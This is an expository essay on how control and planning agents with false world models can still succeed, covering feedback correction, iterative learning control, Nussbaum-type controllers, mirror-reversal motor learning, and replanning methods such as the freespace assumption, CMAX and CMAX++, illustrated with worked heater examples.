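# Whether an agent with a false model of the world can still succeed by learning and correcting its plans

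## What it means to act on a false model

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Thermostats and people are both agents in this sense. Many agents choose actions using a model, which is an internal representation, such as an equation or a map, of how the environment is and how it responds to actions. The agent uses the model and the goal to derive a plan, which may be a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing them as events unfold. A model is false if it misrepresents at least one fact about the environment or one of its responses.

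Most working models are false by that standard, yet agents that use them still succeed at tasks such as heating buildings and winning games. Control engineers, planning researchers, statisticians and philosophers have tried to explain when a false model allows success. Their work bears on three questions. Can an agent make up for a false model by correcting its actions, its plans or the model itself as results come in? What happens to a successful agent when its environment changes? And if success is the evidence that a model is true, or that an agent has learned something, do "true" and "learned" mean anything other than "successful"?

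### Predicting, acting and correcting

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), gives the standard formal description of an agent and its environment. At each time step t, the agent observes the environment's state, S_t, and selects an action, A_t. One step later, it receives a numerical reward, R_{t+1}, and observes a new state, S_{t+1}. The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment completely by giving the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. An agent's model is its own version of this function, p̂, and the model is false if p̂ differs from p anywhere.

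An agent with a model can add two steps to this loop. Before acting, it uses p̂ to predict the result of each available action. After acting, it compares its prediction with what it observes. If they differ, the agent may change its next action in proportion to the error, make a new plan from its current state, or revise p̂.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors. The boundary is set by what the agent controls rather than what it knows. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. A true model therefore does not guarantee success, though it is harder to settle whether success requires one.

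### A heater with the wrong number

Suppose a controller must warm a room to 20 degrees above the outside temperature. Each unit of power actually adds g = 2 degrees, so u units bring the room to 2u degrees above outside. The controller believes that each unit adds ĝ = 4 degrees, meaning only that it stores the number 4 and uses it in its calculations.

The controller plans by solving ĝu = 20, which gives u = 20/4 = 5. It applies 5 units and predicts that the room will settle 20 degrees above the outside temperature. Reaching that goal actually takes 10 units, so the room settles only 2 × 5 = 10 degrees above outside, 10 degrees short.

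An ordinary thermostat could not make quite this mistake. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) use it as an example of a trivial agent. Its goal is to maintain the room's temperature, and its only actions are heat on and heat off. The controller here has to choose how much power to use, and it needs an estimate of the effect of each unit of power to choose well on the first attempt.

The controller can infer from the reading of 10 degrees that its model is wrong somewhere, but not where. Each unit may add only 2 degrees, or each may add 4 while an open window lowers the temperature by a constant 10 degrees. Both explanations fit the reading, but the room needs 10 units in the first case and 7.5 in the second. The controller does not have to decide between them. It could leave ĝ at 4 and keep adjusting the power in proportion to the remaining shortfall, which works if the adjustments are not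 too large for the true g.

Applying 5 units was rational by the definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A rational agent selects the action that it expects to do best, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. The controller did that and still failed. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who sees no traffic, starts across the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner. His decision was rational too. But his accident is unlikely to happen again, whereas the controller will fall 10 degrees short every evening until something in it changes. Russell and Norvig therefore say that a rational agent should also learn what it can to compensate for partial or incorrect prior knowledge.

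### Four ways a model can be false

The heater's model has the right form but one wrong value. Temperature does rise in proportion to power, so the controller only needs to correct ĝ, and the model becomes true when ĝ = 2.

When the model's structure is wrong, no such setting exists. If the walls store heat, tonight's temperature depends on this afternoon's power as well as the present power, but the formula ĝu has no term for the walls. A Markov decision process requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, and here a thermometer reading alone does not. The best value of ĝ may be 2 on one evening and 3 on another. A controller that can adjust only ĝ is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses available to it is true of the environment.

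A model can also leave out something that could happen. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the same plugging movements without it. It acts as if a ball it has fetched can't be lost. The heater's controller has the same defect if its model has no state in which the mains supply fails. Such a model may predict perfectly for years, so the defect is hard to find by checking predictions against results.

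Finally, some errors don't affect any decision. Suppose the heater has only two settings, off and 10 units, and the controller must keep the room at least 15 degrees above outside. The false model predicts that 10 units will warm the room by 40 degrees, and the true figure is 20. Both are above 15, so the controller picks the same setting it would with a correct model, and the error that ruined the first task does no damage here. Whether an error is harmless therefore depends on the error, the goal and the available actions together, and wrong values, wrong structures and missing possibilities can all be harmless in some tasks. A harmless error can also become harmful without warning. If an engineer adds a 5-unit setting, the controller will predict 20 degrees from it, choose it to save power, and leave the room only 10 degrees above outside.

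### Three senses of success

Any standard of success has to measure the state of the environment, not the agent's opinion of its own performance. Otherwise, as Russell and Norvig point out, an agent could achieve perfection by deluding itself. For example, a heating controller whose thermometer reads 10 degrees too high would register complete success in a cold room.

The least demanding standard of success is to reach a goal once. A robot in a maze meets it by getting out, however many wrong turns it takes. Designers who care about speed often move towards a stricter standard by setting a reward of −1 for every step before the robot escapes.

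Other tasks, such as controlling a chemical process or heating a building, have no end point. The agent succeeds by staying within acceptable bounds, for instance by keeping the building between 18 and 22 degrees warmer than the air outside. It gains nothing by being more exact than the bounds require, but going outside them even once counts as a failure.

The third standard is low long-run regret. Regret is how much less the agent achieved than it would have by acting in the best available way. If V*(T) is the best attainable total over T steps and V(T) is the agent's total, the regret is V*(T) − V(T), and a common aim is for the average per step, (V*(T) − V(T))/T, to shrink towards zero. Suppose the heater loses one point each day for every degree by which it misses the target, and it loses 10 points on the first day. If the controller gets the power right from the second day on, its total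 regret stays at 10, and after a hundred days the average is 0.1.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. A heater that swings between 5 and 35 degrees above the outside temperature repeatedly reaches its goal of 20, but it also breaks any reasonable bounds and accumulates regret every day. Agents with the same average performance can also behave very differently. Russell and Norvig compare two cleaning robots with the same average cleanliness, one that always does a mediocre job and one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks, and leave the reader to decide which is better.

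An agent with a false model may suffer large losses before it discovers the error, and its average performance can hide them. A proof that the agent eventually succeeds doesn't show how large these losses will be. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that earns 1 point for each empty can it collects and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. If the robot's model overrates the battery, the robot may discover this by running flat, losing the points from three cans each time. That is tolerable as long as someone comes to rescue it. If no one does, the first flat battery is a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer recover the success it could have had. Similarly, a room left 10 degrees too cold for one night may only be uncomfortable, or its pipes may freeze and burst.

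### Why every real agent faces the problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that no agent inside its own environment can have the complete and true model that would avoid these problems, at least not in any straightforward way. The paper contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei is outside the game, acts on it only through the game controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. Emmy is part of her environment, so a fully detailed model of it would have to include a fully detailed model of herself. That part alone would be as big as she is, leaving no room for the rest of the world. Even the heater's controller is in Emmy's position, since its circuits slightly warm the room whose temperature they predict.

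The argument from size rules out storing an exact copy of something inside itself, but a compact procedure for generating the copy may still fit. A finite string cannot contain an exact copy of itself as a proper part, because the part is shorter than the whole. But a program can generate its own complete source code, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a procedure as a full self-description. Demski and Garrabrant similarly concede that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of the world but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. If the agent has to act before it can compute a consequence, it can't use that consequence in its decision, just as it couldn't use a fact it didn't know.

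Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a different argument, which does not depend on size, that a predictor cannot infer its own answer. He represents a predictor by two functions of the whole history u of the universe. X(u) is the predictor's setup, including the question it considers, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The predictor "infers" a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to "does Γ equal γ?". This means that in every history with X(u) = x, Y(u) is 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ. If Γ is the predictor's own answer Y and γ is −1, a correct answer would require Y to be 1 exactly when it is −1, which is impossible.

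The proof does not depend on physics or computing power, so it holds even in a finite, deterministic universe. But it shows only that a given predictor cannot reliably infer one rather contrived quantity, which a second predictor may be able to infer. Less contrived cases arise wherever others react to a prediction. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who must draw the final route of an unfinished road, knowing that the construction crew will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Knowledge of the present is also limited. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

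Even idealised agents can have a false model of the world. The best-known is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that predict well. AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the environments the first one considers, so proofs that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply. Theorists have fixed this by giving the agents access to a "reflective oracle", but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the resulting agent still needs unlimited computation.

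Researchers disagree about how much the limit matters in practice. Javed and Sutton's 2024 "big world hypothesis" is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which is that the internal representations of different AI models converge as the models grow. If that is right, training in a good enough simulator might bring an agent's model close to the process that generates its observations.

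Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) support the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the agent as a finite machine that runs inside a larger computation, and prove that there is always some behaviour it cannot produce and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The result about learning carries less weight than it seems to, because it holds for an objective they devised, which rewards an agent for behaviour that a predictor can follow only if it keeps learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero on that objective almost by definition. An agent with a different objective, such as a heater with a fixed target temperature, need not do worse when it stops learning.

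An incomplete model need not be false. If the heater controller's model specified only that each unit of power adds between 1 and 9 degrees, it would be true but nearly useless, since any setting from about 2 to 20 units might be right. To act, the controller has to choose a setting, and choosing one for a target of 20 degrees amounts to acting as if g had a particular value. The embedded-agency argument shows that agents must act on less than the whole truth, not that every agent's model contains a falsehood. But an agent that fills the gaps with definite figures will get some of them wrong.

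## Correcting actions while the model stays false

The heater's controller left the room 10 degrees short because it stored ĝ = 4, while each unit of power really adds g = 2 degrees. The simplest remedy leaves ĝ alone. The controller waits for the room to settle, reads the remaining error, and uses its false model to turn that error into a change of power:

next power = last power + (remaining error)/ĝ

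Feedback correction changes the next action in proportion to the last observed error, without changing the model. After the first attempt the error is 10 degrees, so the controller adds 10/4 = 2.5 units to the original 5, and the room warms to 15 degrees above the outside temperature. The next correction adds 5/4 = 1.25 units and brings the room to 17.5 degrees above. With further corrections the power approaches 10 units, although the controller never calculates that figure.

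### Size and sign

Let u_k be the power on the kth attempt and e_k = 20 − gu_k the error it leaves. The next error is then

e_{k+1} = 20 − g(u_k + e_k/ĝ) = e_k − (g/ĝ)e_k = (1 − g/ĝ)e_k

Each error is therefore a fixed multiple of the previous one. The errors converge to zero exactly when that multiple is strictly between −1 and 1, which means that g/ĝ is strictly between 0 and 2.

Three false models show what can happen. Suppose the machine can cool as well as heat, so power can be negative, and g is 2 throughout.

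| Stored ĝ | g/ĝ | Each error is multiplied by | Power applied | Errors in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 | 10, 5, 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 25, −12.5, 43.75 | −30, 45, −67.5 |
| −4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −5, −12.5, −23.75 | 30, 45, 67.5 |

With ĝ = 0.8, the controller's estimate of its effect on the room is too low, so it overcorrects. It overheats the room by 30 degrees, then cools it far too much, and each overshoot is 1.5 times as large as the last. With ĝ = −4, the estimate has the wrong sign. The controller runs the cooler when the room needs warming, which makes the room colder, and it responds by cooling harder.

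The distance between the stored number and the true one is a poor guide to whether the controller succeeds. It succeeds with a stored value of 4 but fails with 0.8, even though 0.8 is closer to the true value of 2. Any overestimate works eventually. If ĝ were 200, a hundred times the true value, each correction would remove 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error would take about 69 corrections.

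A designer can use this asymmetry by applying only a fraction α of each correction, which changes the condition to 0 < αg/ĝ < 2. A small enough α meets this condition whenever ĝ has the right sign. With ĝ = 0.8 and α = 0.2, for example, each error is half the one before. When ĝ = −4, which has the wrong sign, each error is 1 + α/2 times the last, so a smaller α slows the growth of the errors but cannot stop it.

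A real machine's limits stop the errors from growing forever, but the controllers still fail. If the heater can't cool, the controller with ĝ = 0.8 alternates between 25 units and none, so the room swings between 50 degrees warmer than outside and no warmer at all. The controller with ĝ = −4 never switches the heater on.

Even when correction works, the model stays as false as it was at the start. With ĝ = 4 and the power at 10 units, the model predicts 40 degrees and the thermometer reads 20. If someone asked for 30 degrees and the controller planned afresh, it would choose 7.5 units and reach only 15 degrees, because correcting the power for one task did not change ĝ. The same rule would also work with an open window, because a constant loss of 10 degrees leaves the multiplier at 1 − g/ĝ. All of this assumes that g stays constant between attempts.

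### Real trials with a crude model

Iterative learning control applies the same idea to a task that a machine repeats, such as an industrial robot tracing the same path. After each run, the controller adjusts its command for every moment of the next run. *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control* (Vemula, Sun and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this method, which removes disturbances that recur, from ordinary feedback, which copes well with disturbances that differ from run to run. Lecture notes from the University of Washington, *Iterative Learning Control*, compare the method to target shooting. A shooter whose first shot misses the bull's-eye shifts their aim to the other side and keeps adjusting until a shot hits, without needing to find out whether wind or a badly set sight caused the miss.

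*Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) brought this method into reinforcement learning. The agent observes outcomes in real trials and uses a crude model only to work out in which direction to adjust its actions. Similarly, a novice driver who takes a corner too wide can see the error, and needs only a very rough idea of how cars steer to know that the wheel should turn further next time.

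The algorithm starts with the best plan according to the model. The agent carries out the plan in the real system and records the states it passes through. For each time step, it adds a correction to the model's prediction equal to the observed error, so that the patched model reproduces the run exactly. It then uses the patched model to calculate which small change to the plan would improve the result, makes that change, and repeats the process.

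The patch corrects the model's prediction for that one run but doesn't change how its predictions vary with the action. On the heater, the first run gives 10 degrees where the model predicted 20, so the patched model is 4u − 10. Setting this equal to 20 gives u = 7.5, the same power that feedback correction gave. The patch amounts to assuming that something, such as an open window, takes away 10 degrees. Nothing does, and after the next run the assumed loss has to be 15 degrees. The power still approaches 10 units, even though the assumption is false after every run.

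The guarantee depends on the model's slopes, the rates at which the next state changes with the present state and with the action. The model's predictions may be far off. If its slopes are within ε of the true ones, the agent's calculated direction of improvement differs from the true one by at most Kε, where K depends on such things as the length of the task and the size of the rewards. If the agent also goes the best possible distance in each calculated direction, it ends in a region where little local improvement remains, and the bound on what remains shrinks with ε. But the proof assumes a deterministic, smoothly behaving system, and it shows only that small changes can't improve the final plan much. A very different plan might be far better. According to the lecture notes, the method also tends in practice to oscillate near the optimum without settling.

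Abbeel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a radio-controlled car that had to follow a set path. The weave of the carpet was enough to pull the car away from the path its model predicted. They reported near-optimal performance with a crude model and a few real trials.

Vemula and colleagues later studied how much the real trials contribute by comparing iterative learning control with a controller that relies only on the false model. They considered linear systems where the cost combines distance from the target with control effort. In the heater example, suppose the cost is the square of the temperature error plus the square of the power. With g = 2, the best setting is 8 units, with a cost of 80. A controller that relies only on ĝ = 4 chooses about 4.7 units, with a cost of 134. A controller that corrects from real readings, but still uses ĝ to estimate how much extra power would raise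 the temperature, settles at about 8.9 units, with a cost of 84. So when an agent has to balance one goal against another, correction no longer removes all the harm from a wrong slope, and the agent stays slightly off the best compromise however long it keeps correcting.

The worst-case bounds show the same pattern. Suppose the model is wrong only at the first time step, by ε_A about how the state carries over and by ε_B about the effect of the action. Ignoring constants, the excess cost of relying on the model is at most (ε_A + ε_A² + ε_B + ε_B²)², compared with (ε_A + ε_B)² for iterative learning control. The first bound is about a fifth larger than the second if both errors are 0.1, and four times as large if both are 1. But the theorems hold only while the modelling errors stay below certain limits, so the support for iterative learning control under very large errors comes mainly from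 simulations. In one, the controller had to manage a pendulum using a model with the wrong mass. The two methods did about equally well up to a mass error of 0.07 in the simulation's units. Iterative learning control stayed near the optimum up to an error of 0.15, by which point relying on the model had become much worse. Beyond 0.15, iterative learning control deteriorated too.

Their analysis also requires both halves of the heater's condition. The step sizes must be chosen carefully to handle errors of size, and the real effect of a correction must never point more than 90 degrees away from the intended change. For a single number like the heater's power, this means g and ĝ must not have opposite signs.

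### Reaching in a mirror

People also correct their movements without working out what went wrong. In a standard experiment, a participant reaches for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor on a screen shows its position. If the experimenter rotates the cursor's path, people correct course even on the first distorted reach. With practice, they gradually learn to start in the right direction, as *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* (2025) describes.

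A mirror reversal is different, for the same reason that ĝ = −4 is. In *Mirror reversal and visual rotation are learned and consolidated via separate mechanisms*, Telgen, Parvin and Diedrichsen (2014) describe a reach towards a target at −20 degrees that sends the cursor to 20 degrees, a miss of 40. The cause might be a rotation that adds 40 degrees to every movement, or a mirror that swaps left and right. Suppose the participant shifts the next reach by a tenth of the error, to −24 degrees. With the rotation, the cursor goes to 16 degrees and the error falls to 36, but with the mirror, the cursor goes to 24 degrees and the error rises to 44. Telgen and colleagues put the limit for correcting rotations this way at roughly 90 degrees, and the condition in Vemula and colleagues' proof would give the same limit.

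In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) report three experiments with 47 participants who reached under mirror-reversed vision. Implicit adaptation, the part of the adjustment that people make without intending to, made the participants' errors larger.

Hadjiosif and colleagues used this result to question a leading theory of motor learning, which holds that the brain revises a forward model, which predicts the results of motor commands, and then plans movements with the revised model. Alternatively, errors could adjust the commands directly. The two theories predict almost the same behaviour under ordinary distortions, so earlier experiments had not distinguished them. A mirror can distinguish them, because someone who learned what the mirror does and planned accordingly should miss by less. The course of adaptation over time, and its pattern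 across targets, fitted direct adjustment and not the revised forward model. If Hadjiosif and colleagues are right, some human skill works by the heater's rule. People could still have a correct model of the mirror, since a forward model could be growing more accurate alongside a process that doesn't use it.

The process continues even when people know about the mirror. Telgen and colleagues told their participants about the reversal in advance. Fifteen of them made 1,440 mirrored reaches over two days, under pressure to start quickly. Even after both sessions, their fastest responses went in the unmirrored direction, and only slower ones were correct.

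These participants could also aim deliberately, which might have disturbed the automatic process. Wang and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, tried to separate automatic correction from deliberate aiming. They fixed the cursor's direction at the mirror image of the target, whatever the hand did, and told participants to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. Thirteen people completed 3,636 trials over three days. Automatic correction made their hands drift in the direction that would increase the error in a real mirror, and the drift had weakened only moderately by the third day. The error could not grow in this experiment because the cursor didn't respond to the direction of the hand.

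Yet people do learn to draw in mirrors, and dentists learn to drill teeth they see in one. Deliberate strategy is part of the explanation. *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* (2025) counted 42 of 50 participants as having learned a mirror reversal when they could see their errors directly, but only 33 of 71 when they received the error as a number. But strategy may be too slow for following a moving target. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, people who had practised tracking under a rotation kept compensating by about 25 degrees after it ended. People who had practised with a mirror showed no such aftereffect, which suggests they had built a new controller and left the old one as it was. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* supports another account, in which the brain re-estimates the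 sign of the response. After training, its participants often adjusted correctly when a target jumped, without first moving the wrong way. On either account, people learn the mirror reversal by changing something that simple feedback correction holds fixed.

### Doing without the sign

In 1983 the control theorist A. S. Morse conjectured that, for a basic class of systems, no smooth controller with a single internal variable could succeed unless its designer knew the sign of the system's response. Roger Nussbaum refuted it the same year in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*.

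Fu and Barmish (1986) set out the problem in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*. A quantity x changes at the rate ax + qu, where u is the control. The controller must bring x to zero, knowing only that a is positive and q is not zero. Because a is positive, x moves away from zero when left alone, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand. The number q corresponds to the heater's g, and its sign determines whether a given u pushes x toward zero or away from it.

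One controller of Nussbaum's type keeps a running total z of the squared error x² and applies u = xz² cos z. As z grows, cos z alternates between positive and negative, so the controller pushes first one way and then the other, harder each time because of the factor z². Whatever the sign of q, it eventually pushes the right way hard enough to drive x to zero. The total then stops growing, and the control rule stops changing.

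The proof is short. The rate of change of x²/2 is x(ax + qu) = (a + qz² cos z)x², and x² is the rate at which z grows. Adding up from a start at z = 0 and x = x₀ gives

x²/2 = x₀²/2 + az + q[(z² − 2) sin z + 2z cos z]

If z grew without limit, the term qz² sin z would swing ever more widely in both directions and outgrow az, so the right-hand side would at some point be negative for either sign of q. That is impossible, because the left-hand side is half a square. So z must stay finite, which means that the total squared error is finite and x goes to zero. The controller never estimates a or q.

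x can grow much larger before it settles at zero. If a = 1 and x starts at 1, the formula gives a peak of about 2.3 when q = 1 and about 7.1 when q = −1. In the second case the first push goes the right way but is too weak, and the controller then pushes the wrong way for a long stretch before it turns back. Brogliato (1992) calls this violent early behaviour the main drawback of the approach. Fu and Barmish simulated a related controller that needs even less advance knowledge, based on work by Bengt Mårtensson, and x rose from 1 to 300,000 before it came down. A proof that x ends at zero sets no useful limit on such a peak. In any environment with a trap, such as pipes that freeze and burst, the agent may destroy its chance of success while it is still finding out which way to push.

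Measurement noise is another problem, because the total z grows whenever the reading differs from zero. Small but persistent noise can therefore keep z growing after x has become small. The controller then starts swinging between the two directions again, which Fu and Barmish show can destabilise the system.

Their own solution requires the designer to know more at the start, namely a limit on the system's complexity and a closed, bounded set of possibilities that contains the true system. For the heater, it would be enough to know that g lies either between 1 and 4 or between −4 and −1. The designer can then prepare a finite list of control rules that includes a working one for each possibility. The controller tries them in order, moving on when the squared output over the latest interval hasn't fallen enough from the interval before. It switches rules only finitely many times, and the deviation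 never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting size. The designer doesn't need to know the sign of g, but must exclude responses too weak for any rule on the list to control.

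## Replanning around the model's errors

Feedback correction helps an agent that takes the right kind of action in the wrong amount. It cannot help a robot whose map omits a wall, because changing speed will not get the robot through the wall. The robot needs a different route, which it may find by replanning, or making a new plan from the current state when a prediction fails. Replanning can work even for a robot that starts with no map.

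### Treating unseen ground as clear

Koenig and Smirnov (1997), in *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption*, describe a popular rule for crossing unknown terrain. The robot treats all ground as passable until it finds otherwise. It plans a shortest route to its goal and follows it until something blocks the way, then marks the obstacle on its map and plans a new shortest route from where it stands. *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods*, by Mudgal, Tovey and Koenig, reports that D-star, an algorithm of this kind, steered an autonomous vehicle 1,410 metres to its goal across unfamiliar ground with slag heaps, trees, rocks and debris.

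The robot's first map is almost certainly false, but the robot will still get to any reachable goal if the map is finite and it can undo every move. Suppose the terrain is a grid of squares, and the robot discovers a blocked square only by trying to enter it. It marks only squares that really are blocked, so it never rules out an open route. Because it can retrace its steps, it can always get back to that route, so it always has a route to try. Each attempt ends either at the goal or at a blocked square that was not on the map, and there are only finitely many such squares. The argument fails if the robot can slide down a bank too steep to climb, since a plan that assumes unmarked squares are open may then leave it stuck where it cannot reach the goal.

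The same reasoning limits how far the robot travels. On a map of n squares, it makes at most n plans of at most n moves each, or n² moves in all. This limit is very loose. In *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain*, Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003) proved that the method's worst case is at most about √n times the best possible, which lowers the limit to n√n. Mudgal and colleagues lowered it further, to n log n on grids. For 10,000 squares, ignoring constant factors, the three limits are 100 million, 1 million and about 92,000 moves.

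Their proof first shows that the total distance is at most n plus the sum of the detours, where a detour is the shortest apparently open route from one side of an obstacle to the other. If a detour is long, unblocking the obstacle would close a long loop in the map. A map whose loops are all long can have few links beyond those needed to keep it connected, so long detours must be rare.

The method is not the best possible in the worst case, because some grids force the robot to travel a distance proportional to n log n/log log n. A robot that searches depth-first, backing out of every dead end by the way it came in, visits every reachable place in at most 2n moves. However, the ratio between the two distances grows very slowly with n. In *Greedy Mapping of Terrain*, Koenig, Tovey and Halliburton designed a map to make the robot travel far under a closely related method, in which it always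 heads for the nearest unvisited place. Even on a version with about 31 billion places, the robot's journey was only 4.9 times that number. Depth-first search also makes no use of what the robot already knows about the terrain.

### Avoiding actions that the model gets wrong

A blocked square is easy to add to a map, but other errors are harder to correct. Suppose a robot arm plans with a simulator in which a heavy dumbbell is modeled as light. When the arm reaches the limit of its strength, the robot can detect that the dumbbell has stopped rising, but it can't tell from that alone how heavy the dumbbell is. The simulator may also be too complex to alter while the robot works. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for such cases called CMAX, which penalizes actions whose results the simulator has mispredicted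 and leaves the simulator unchanged.

Let f̂(s, a) be the state that the model predicts after action a in state s. Let |S| be the number of states, and let every action cost between 0 and 1. The robot repeats four steps until it reaches its goal:

1. Plan the cheapest route from the current state, using f̂ and the current costs.
2. Take the first action on that route.
3. Compare the resulting state with f̂(s, a).
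4. If they differ, add (s, a) to a list of known errors and raise its cost to |S|.

The penalty is |S| because the ordinary actions on a route that never repeats a state cost less than |S| in total. So the planner will choose any route without known errors over any route with one. The robot can flag an action after one unexpected result, but it might need many trials to learn what the action really does.

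CMAX succeeds by learning where its simulator's predictions fail, without learning what happens instead. The simulator stays false throughout. But if the robot's model is everything it uses to represent how the environment responds, then the list of known errors is a true part of that model.

The guarantee for CMAX makes the strong assumption that, until the robot reaches the goal, there is always a route there with no known errors. The route may contain errors that the robot has not yet found. If the assumption holds, and the robot's initial estimates of the remaining cost are consistent with one another and never too high, the robot reaches the goal within |S|² steps. If it also searches all the way to the goal each time it plans, it arrives within |S|(|X| + 1) steps, where |X| is the number of state–action pairs that the model gets wrong.

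The second bound comes from counting plans. With a full search, the robot follows one plan until it reaches the goal or meets a new error. It can meet at most |X| new errors, so it follows at most |X| + 1 plans, each with at most |S| steps. With 25 states and 3 wrong transitions, it needs at most 25 × (3 + 1) = 100 steps. If those states form a five-by-five grid, an unobstructed path between opposite corners takes only 8 steps, so the bound is a poor estimate of how long the robot will take, though it does guarantee that the robot will reach the goal.

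In large or continuous spaces, a robot may never return to exactly the same state, so flagging single states would achieve little. CMAX instead penalizes the same action in every state within a chosen distance of the error. If that distance is too small, the robot keeps rediscovering the same obstacle, and if it is too large, the penalties may cover the only way through. CMAX leaves small discrepancies to feedback correction.

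### Missing obstacles and hidden ice

Vemula and colleagues tested CMAX on a simulated gripper that had to push a cube to a target around obstacles missing from its model. Each method had 20 trials of up to 1,000 steps. CMAX succeeded in 80% of them, and a planner with the true model succeeded in 85%, a difference of one trial. Two other planners learned corrections to the model as they went. One used a neural network and succeeded in 15% of trials, while the other averaged the errors it had observed nearby and succeeded in 50%. Vemula and colleagues attribute these failures to the number of real pushes the planners needed before their corrections became useful.

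In its successful trials, CMAX took 192 steps on average, compared with 364 for the planner with the true model. Every planner began with cost estimates that suited an empty table, and the planner whose model included the obstacles spent much of its time revising them, so the lower step count isn't evidence that the false model was better.

They also tried CMAX on a real robot arm, which had to move a heavy dumbbell past an obstacle. The model treated the dumbbell as light. When the arm could not lift it over the obstacle, it carried the dumbbell round behind instead. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light block that the arm could lift over the top.

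A simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells better shows how many errors CMAX can tolerate. Some cells were icy, and a robot moving left or right on them slid two cells when the model predicted one. Vemula and colleagues compared CMAX with a planner that corrected its model after each surprise, and with Q-learning, which learns from experience how many steps it will take to reach the goal after each action, without predicting where the action leads. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over 50 runs.

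| Method | No ice | 40% ice | 80% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 78 | 231 | 2,869 |
| Planner that corrects its model | 78 | 219 | 2,185 |
| Q-learning | 3,914 | 1,220 | 996 |

With no ice, the model was accurate, and using it saved the robot thousands of steps. At 40% ice, the model was wrong in many places but still helped a lot. At 80%, the robot would have done better without it. CMAX also did slightly worse than the planner that corrected its model, so avoiding errors has no special advantage over correcting them when correcting them is easy.

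On a simulated arm with a broken joint and ten million possible states, CMAX succeeded in all ten trials, while the planner that corrected its model succeeded in only three. But CMAX also extended its cost estimates to similar states and the other planner did not, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the model's errors.

### When every route crosses an error

Some tasks cannot be done without actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. Vemula and colleagues give the example of a spring-loaded door that the model treats as an ordinary one. Every push has a different result from the one predicted, so CMAX would penalise every push and could not open the door in a reasonable time. Similarly, a robot that must put a heavy dumbbell on a taller table has to lift it, but the model is wrong about lifting. Once CMAX has flagged all the useful actions, they carry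 the same penalty and the planner has no good way to choose among them.

Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020), in *CMAX++*, deal with this by recording what a mispredicted action costs in practice. When action a in state s leads unexpectedly to state s′, the robot stores

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′)

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and V(s′) is the current estimate of the cost from s′ to the goal. In later searches, the planner uses this number for the flagged action and does not consult the model about where it leads.

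Suppose a step onto ice takes 1 second and the robot slides to a place from which it should need another 6 seconds to reach the goal. CMAX++ stores the total, 7 seconds, for that step. If the best route without ice takes 12 seconds, CMAX++ crosses the ice and CMAX takes the detour. If every route is icy, CMAX++ can still compare them.

In simulation, a wheeled robot had to complete 200 laps of a track with five icy patches. With CMAX it finished in only 2 of 10 runs, because in the others it got stuck in a patch where it had penalised every way out. With CMAX++ it finished in all 10. However, CMAX was faster in the early laps, while CMAX++ was still learning which icy actions were worth taking. A third version favoured CMAX's choices at first and relied on them less in later laps. It also finished all 10 runs and needed fewer steps than either of the others.

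The dumbbell task had a similar result. Vemula and colleagues simulated five versions of the task, each with random start and obstacle locations, and the robot had to complete 20 pick-and-place repetitions in each. On the twentieth repetition, CMAX succeeded in one of the five versions and CMAX++ succeeded in all five. A planner that learned corrections to its model from nearby errors also succeeded in all five, taking about 12 steps on that repetition, compared with 11 for CMAX++. The difference was larger on the first repetition, when this planner took 41 steps and CMAX++ took 17. So learning the model did work in this task, and the main benefit of CMAX++ was that the robot performed well while it was still learning.

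### Why pessimistic errors are worse

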